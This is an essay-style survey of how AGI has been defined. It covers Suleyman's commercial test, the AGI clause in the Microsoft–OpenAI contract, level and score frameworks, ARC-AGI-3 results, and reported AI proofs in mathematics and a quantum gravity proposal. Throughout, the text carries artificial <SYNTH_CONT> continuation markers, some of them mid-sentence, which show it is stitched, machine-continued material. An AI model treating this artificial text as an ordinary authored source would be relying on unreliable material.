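The test has a clear threshold and doesn't require anyone to decide how to weight different jobs. But a single pass could easily be luck. A fair all-or-nothing bet that pays ten times the stake succeeds one time in ten, so the chance of at least one success in seven independent attempts is about 52%. An AI could make a similar bet by spending the whole budget on one fashionable product. Judges would need to see many attempts, including the failures. Even then, the result would depend on competition, since few customers would be left for the thousandth AI to sell the same product.

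The test is also far harder than ordinary work, because very few human shopkeepers could multiply their money tenfold in a few months. Another difficulty is that if the human who signs the contracts also rejects the bad ones, some of the profit is due to that person's judgement.

Suleyman proposed this as a test of what a machine can achieve in the world rather than of AGI, and he set aside whether the machine is "intelligent as such". He called the ability "artificial capable intelligence" and expected it to arrive before AGI. In July 2023 he thought it could be as little as two years away, and two and a half years later he still described it as the next big milestone.

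He argued that passing the test would have consequences well beyond retail, because people conduct most of the world's economic activity partly through screens. That is true, but work done partly through a screen can still require physical labor, as when a builder orders bricks online and someone has to lay them.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Unlike most people who define AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft had to apply their definition, because they wrote it into a contract. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from that announcement to its end seven years later.

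The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Taken literally, the singular excludes a collection of specialist programs that can do most work only as a group.

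OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The board therefore had to apply a definition with no agreed measure, and its decision could deny OpenAI's largest investor access to the technology. Fortune reports that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. Both companies would have struggled to prove whether a declaration was premature.

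#### The $100 billion threshold

In 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit condition to their agreement. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The technology news site The Information saw this in documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes a summary of its report from December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the work definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

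The size of the threshold came from what OpenAI had promised its investors and had nothing to do with intelligence. A different promise would have produced a different definition of AGI. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 show a target of $92 billion in returns from an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The threshold looks like a way to make sure that investors could collect their money before OpenAI withheld its most valuable technology, which is reasonable for a commercial term.

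The profit threshold is a poor test of AGI because narrow products can make enormous profits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising sold through systems that are not generally intelligent. The work condition would have prevented OpenAI from declaring AGI because of a product like that, but only by reintroducing the vague wording that the profit threshold was meant to make precise.

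Profit can also come too late to mark when a system becomes capable. A company might build a system able to do most jobs and earn little from it, because rivals cut their prices or because the system costs too much to run. OpenAI was making a loss when the threshold became public and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The phrase "ability to generate" adds another uncertainty, because accountants can check whether a company has made $100 billion, but judging whether its systems could make that much requires a forecast.

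#### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how near AGI was. Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare it, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted it could be reached, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by OODA Loop. Nadella had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. In March 2025 OpenAI had dropped its founders' idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment, and called the first AGI one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This may well describe the technology better, but it is awkward for a contract under which rights end on a particular day.

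The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would now have much smaller consequences, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, if it came before the access expired in 2030, its access to confidential research methods.

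The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, the worst feature of the original clause, but did much less to clarify the definition. OpenAI announced it without naming members, giving criteria, or explaining who would choose the experts. Independent experts working from the charter's wording would still have had to decide whether to measure work by wages or hours, and whether physical work such as bricklaying counts. They also had no published power to act until OpenAI declared AGI, so they could block a premature claim but couldn't force an overdue one.

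#### The end of the clause

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. The clause was gone by 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032 that is no longer exclusive. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the clause, and so does Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

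Neither company had won the argument about AGI. The immediate cause of the new agreement was a dispute over cloud computing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The clause is gone, but OpenAI has kept its mission. The day before the new agreement, Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

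The Musk trial that spring didn't settle the definition either. The Information reported that AGI came up constantly but nobody discussed it directly. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". They had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

By the time Brockman said "I think we're there" in September 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had replaced a test for AGI with fixed dates, which need no expert panel. None of the published payment or licence terms between them depended on whether he was right.

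## Other standards, and the case for having none

Some researchers would rather test a system's underlying abilities than judge it by what it produces, such as new theories or paid work. They would check how many ordinary mental tasks it can do or how quickly it learns unfamiliar ones. Dario Amodei asks for both scientific brilliance and independent work, while others think nobody should set a threshold for AGI.

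### What a typical person can do

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. His full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. This is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. Minimal AGI doesn't require passing anything like the Einstein test, because a typical person doesn't invent new physics.

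Legg's proposed test has two stages. The system first has to pass a large set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for anything it can't do, with access to every detail of how it works, and the system passes if they find nothing. The search makes it hard for developers to train for the test, because nobody knows in advance what the teams will try. But it is so strict that most people would fail it, since nearly everyone is very bad at something others find easy, such as reading a map or remembering faces. A fair version would have to allow a few failures.

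In 2024 Legg set the bar for AGI at "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus complained that this differed subtly from what he and Legg had discussed publicly the year before and moved the goalposts dramatically. The wording matters because "virtually all" permits gaps and "typical" performance is a much lower bar than expert performance.

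However, the title of *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* gives a good reason to keep the bar low. The essay also distinguishes two meanings of "average". Strong AGI can do everything an average person can do on a computer. Weak AGI has human-level reasoning but may lack other abilities, such as long-term memory. People with severe amnesia can still reason well, and few would deny that they are generally intelligent.

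### Levels instead of a single line

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg also helped to write, grades systems on a scale. It reviews nine earlier definitions and separates performance from generality, which most of them mix together. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. AlphaFold outperforms everyone at predicting protein structures but does little else, so the paper classes it as superhuman and narrow.

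A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its rating is the level it reaches on most of them, so excelling at only a few doesn't raise the rating.

| Level | Performance needed on most cognitive tasks | Earlier definitions that fit this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
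| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Legg; Suleyman |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None given |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | None given; the level for superintelligence |

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. It wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but its mathematics and factual accuracy were too weak for it to earn that rating overall.

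The placements show how differently people use the same word, but some are debatable. The charter requires only that AI "outperform humans". If that means beating a typical worker, the charter belongs two levels lower, at Competent rather than Exceptional. Legg's place is also uncertain, because the scale compares systems with *skilled* adults, and a typical person is skilled at only a few things. If the tasks include tax law and translating Finnish, no individual would count as Competent. The typical-person and skilled-adult standards roughly agree only if the tasks are everyday ones, and Morris and colleagues left the choice of tasks to future benchmarks.

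*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the scale for treating generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This would help classify a system that can do half of all office tasks, which is neither narrow nor fully general.

A second DeepMind team that included Legg worked out how to do the measuring. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults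 who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of people the AI beat in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues describe an AI that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample, which understates how high that bar is. Half of people beat the median on any one faculty, but far fewer beat it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1%. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still well below half. A standard meant to match a typical person would have to be lower.

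The team has so far shown profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. It also left creativity off the list of faculties, since judges disagree about what makes a new idea good. A system could therefore have an excellent profile and still be unable to invent a theory.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does include scores for real systems. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The scores are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests an underlying ability.

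Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points. A system with all 100 points would be AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
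| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
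| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones. Long-term memory storage, for example, offers four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering stories and events, and three for recalling things word for word. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, so developers have no fixed set of questions to train on, but two careful evaluators can give the same system different scores.

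The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could keep learning from experience. Users can partly make up for this by putting a whole project's documents into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to hide a weakness. They argue that this workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks.

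Adding up the points creates a similar problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that strengths in some abilities can hide failures in others. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten separate results as well as the total. Switching to a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root, doesn't solve this neatly, because GPT-5's single zero would reduce its score from 57% to zero. One point for memory storage would then raise it to 49%, which seems far too large an increase for a small improvement in memory.

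*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone applied it to AI, which makes the list hard to adjust to get a preferred answer. But their theory doesn't settle the weights, the tests or the rule for combining results, so the people who adapted it had to choose those themselves. A perfect score requires mastery of all ten areas, so plenty of well-educated adults would fall short.

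In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its 57% is a poor guide to current systems. One co-author, Adam Khoja, used the scale to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could close most of the gaps, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough. In a later introduction to the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. His 95% threshold is easier to meet than the 100% set by Hendrycks and colleagues, since a model could lack almost half of one ability and still pass.

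### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks a list of things a system can already do is the wrong standard for AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. A system trained that way could master a thousand tasks and still fail at the next one. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI similarly, as a system that can learn anything a person can, just as efficiently.

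ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small turn-based games that players have never seen. The games use no language and assume only basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. The foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished. An AI that tries every possible move may eventually win, but it uses far more actions than a person and so scores badly.

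*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game in the benchmark, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5's score as 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The adapter also keeps Astra's reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so they still fit. It gives Astra no hints about the games. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%. This suggests that Astra can work out the games well but loses much of what it has worked out when it has to rely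 on its notes.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter probably gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every company's model plays under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol. The title goes too far, however, because the reasoning that the adapter preserved was Astra's own.

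Burnell and colleagues had warned about this problem in March. They favour testing the whole system, including its tools, but admit that its measured intelligence then depends partly on the harness. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup that let it run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict how patrols would move. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of Astra and its software.

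Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it solved a game. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. The foundation acknowledged that it had been wrong and that Astra had surpassed people on this measure. Other models soon caught up, and by November ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

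ARC Prize still doesn't call any of this AGI. It said at launch that a saturated score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after Astra succeeded. Its definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, while the test uses one kind of game with fixed rules and a definite goal. Real problems are often messier, and nobody may know what would count as solving them. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open whether Astra might qualify.

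The efficiency measure is also incomplete, because it counts actions within a game but not what a model learned beforehand. Joscha Bach's complaint that current systems need to read much of the internet therefore still applies after a perfect score. Chollet's own definition allows for prior knowledge, but it is hard to say how much of Astra's training helped with games designed to be unfamiliar.

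ARC Prize plans harder tests and is considering how to test open-ended innovation. The series would have an end point under the criterion Chollet gave in December 2024, that AGI will be here when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His criterion is very close to Legg's, which involves months of searching for tasks that AI fails, even though he and Legg started from different ideas of intelligence.

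### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and too close to science fiction. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It wouldn't need a body, though it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

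The definition of powerful AI combines parts of the discovery and work standards. A chatbot that could prove great theorems but couldn't manage a week-long project wouldn't meet it, and neither would an office assistant that could work for weeks but had no scientific talent. Powerful AI therefore can't arrive until both abilities exist. In some ways, though, the definition is easier to meet than either standard. It leaves out physical labour, which a plain reading of OpenAI's charter includes. It also requires Nobel-level ability in general, which a system might show without producing a theory as original as relativity.

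Amodei adds that the computers used for training could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Khoja and Hiscott quote his phrase for the result, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The number of copies depends on chips and electricity and isn't a measure of how intelligent each copy is. Amodei includes the number because his essay is about what AI could do for medicine and the economy, and a million brilliant researchers could do far more than one.

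### Objections to any threshold

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the word "general". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. He supports this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to assign each input a yes or a no. Describing all the connections in a brain takes roughly 3 × 10^15 bits, so brains could carry out at most about 2^(3 × 10^15) of those assignments, which is a tiny fraction of them.

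The calculation is right, but it proves little about AGI. Almost all of those assignments are random lists with no pattern to learn, and no physical machine could carry out more than a tiny share of them either. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that their disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". Someone who accepts his point can replace "AGI" with "human-level AI", but must still decide which humans and which tasks to use.

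Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that AI won't suddenly transform the economy by reaching a particular level of capability. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because anyone could see it had happened and its consequences were immediate. AI affects the economy only as firms build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Businesses and governments therefore couldn't use an announcement of AGI to decide what to do.

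The quiet reaction to September's announcements fits their view. But their argument depends on adoption staying slow, and a system that could do most jobs independently might also do much of the work needed for businesses to adopt it. Their argument is also about economic effects, while a government worried about AI-designed weapons would care what a system could do even if no business had adopted it. Even so, a threshold for that danger would be more useful to the government than one for AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and opposes using AGI even as a research goal.

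Altman objects that the term is too poorly defined to matter. When an interviewer asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said "I don't think it matters", and added that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", Information Age reported. He has a reasonable point that continuous progress has no natural threshold, but superintelligence is no better defined than AGI. Toby Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term", but suggested that it means a lot to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

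Blaise Agüera y Arcas accepts a threshold but puts it in the past. Early language models learned only to predict the next word, and he argues that this task is special because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much wider range of abilities. Musser notes that people are different, since someone who loses language through brain damage may still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, so there is no fixed limit on what a user can ask of them.

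He has a good case that these models were general in a way chess programs never were. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential, but say it has to come with adequate performance. A model that attempts every kind of mathematics and often gets it wrong isn't yet doing what people hoped AGI would do. Even if we move the threshold back to 2023, governments and workers still need to know when AI will be reliable enough to replace people.

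The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers the complaint that AGI is too vague by arguing that a vague destination is clear from far away and that people dispute it only when they arrive. Travellers leaving Edinburgh for London agree which way to go and that they aren't there yet. They can argue about whether London begins at the motorway around it or at Charing Cross only near the end of the trip. Similarly, a forecaster in 2005 could have predicted AGI in 25 years without worrying much about a definition that might shift the date by three. For a forecaster who says "two years" today, a three-year shift is longer than the forecast itself.

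On this view, the arguments about Astra are a sign of how far AI has come, since nobody made a serious case that Deep Blue was AGI. But they are fairly weak evidence, because even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, convinced some of its users that it understood them. Irving's reply also depends on the rival definitions being met at around the same time. If AI could do everything a typical person can by 2028 but nothing passed the Einstein test until 2050, people using the word "AGI" would have meant two different things.

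## What AI has achieved in mathematics and science

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They achieved much less in physics, where a new theory takes longer to check than a proof. By Hassabis's ranking, nearly all of these results belong at the lowest level, because people had posed the problems long before. Some also contain new ideas, whose importance mathematicians have only begun to assess.

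### Two very hard exams

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark on which OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for Astra. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its roughly 50 problems, many of which could take a specialist weeks to solve. Each problem has one definite answer, such as a very large number, so a computer can mark it and guessing doesn't help. This format doesn't test proofs, which are most of what research mathematicians publish, and a system can sometimes reach the right answer through an argument with gaps.

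Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for 50 unpublished calculations, most of which an expert could finish in about a day without AI. Some contributors used old research notes, but more changed the details of a problem they had recently solved. One problem took a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions and asked for the equivalent result in four. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

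With web search, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of under $3 each. Without search it solved 46, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Several of Astra's correct answers seemed wrong at first, until the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The team ran each system only once, so a gap of one or two problems means little.

None of the other models solved the problem Astra missed either. It requires finding an equation that would produce a given curve, which is closer to working out a law from data than to an ordinary calculation. Zahavy thinks language models can't invent the assumptions behind a theory, and this failure fits his view. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single question that depends partly on a play on words.

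Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to a new case. Physicists reach that stage only after they have a theory, a good question to ask of it, and a way to turn the question into a calculation. In the team's experience, AI systems asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and they are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting. The team couldn't measure either weakness and accepts that other physicists may have had different experiences.

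### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If they do, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple estimate. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which gives similar control over primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

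Alpöge chose the problem, which he had planned to attempt since he was a student. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work, which began with a result OpenAI had released on 6 October and ended on 16 November. Alpöge had Claude try to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy setting", then guided it to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

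Their argument adapts one that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function that equals zero many times over at certain points, a property called multiplicity. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but nobody knew a good equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude instead used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, and Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

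Using a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity seems new, although Stepanov's strategy and theta lifts are both decades old. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. The proof therefore looks like a powerful new method within existing mathematics. It is too early to say whether it also contains a concept that mathematicians will use elsewhere.

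Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean version, about 17 million lines in a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how people checked it using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier: whether the formal statement matched the ordinary one, whether the code ran, whether it proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the code independently. Other checkers confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis already in Lean's standard library, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. The Lean community certified it the next day.

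Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had produced a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat. That is less than 0.5% of the original length, so most of the first version was unnecessary. A proof that people can read now seems much more likely.

In an earlier attempt in August, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 other copies of itself to check them. It did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of Sumner's request. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as author and credits Sumner with posing the problem.

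Claude had therefore moved from a problem it couldn't solve to a related one it could. Chandra and colleagues found that AI systems were bad at making this kind of move. It was a small step towards choosing its own questions, because mathematicians had been raising the minimum share of zeros for decades. The number theorist James Maynard said at the time that these methods offered no way to prove the hypothesis itself.

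### Unique games and other open problems

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, is about puzzles with many simple rules, where each rule links two unknowns so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard in general to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. If he was right, many other problems are hard to solve even approximately. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

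OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with more than 370 other results. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that an advisory group including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten had recommended the release, and that the Unique Games proof came with a Lean check. According to Torres, most of the results came from a single prompt. People still chose the questions for these single-prompt results, but they contributed far less than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof.

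Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. She also told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof read like the work of someone "on psychedelics" and cited earlier papers without explaining how they helped. She made both comments within about a day of the release, before anyone had understood the argument, so her opinion may change. Human researchers had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish an important result of their own after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

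On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem asks whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can break down, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof and that Astra then translated it into Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof doesn't confirm the written argument. In November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, also making heavy use of AI, released a proof for fluids with no outside force acting on them. They built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one exists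 close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected ways to solve the problem, so at least the overall strategy was not new.

AI systems have also solved problems by finding counterexamples. In July Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra. He thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In another case, described in Quanta Magazine, AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, which suggests the AI did more than repeat what it had read.

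On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in *n*, the width of the grid. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic proved that the number grows at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* > 0, while OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial because the power of the logarithm is greater than 1. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, which is far more than either lower bound when *n* is large.

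### The proposed theory of quantum gravity

The "candidate framework" for quantum gravity comes from an 83-page paper by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. He developed several of its derivations and proofs with Astra over months, using about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026). Altman and Brockman shared the paper, and Chandrasekaran thanks Altman in the acknowledgements.

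In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) starts from general relativity and divides spacetime into regions called causal diamonds. Each lies between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the surface of a region, applies quantum rules to what remains, and joins the regions together. He argues that a region of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. He uses this to derive the standard formula for black hole entropy, and he also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies.

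Physicists who responded in the first few days were sceptical. Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, wrote that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he objects that it obtains the entropy without counting a black hole's states and that the argument for finitely many states assumes its own conclusion. The paper also takes a central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents compare the paper with 21 known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found that it solved one minor obstacle, avoided seven, dealt with six by assumption and didn't mention the other seven. He hasn't checked all of their work, so his own objections deserve more weight than the agents' count. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026),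 on the physics blog atdotde, also found important problems that need answers.

Mogni (2026) makes a more precise objection in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*. Chandrasekaran limits the size of a region by limiting how long light takes to cross part of it, as measured by a kind of gravitational clock. Gravitational waves increase the clock's reading, and in quantum theory they can never be completely still. Mogni shows that, in a simplified version of the theory, this unavoidable motion pushes the lowest possible reading above any limit as the calculation includes finer detail, so no states remain. Subtracting the motion avoids this problem but leaves infinitely many states in another simplified version. The full theory might still work, so Mogni has found a gap in the argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

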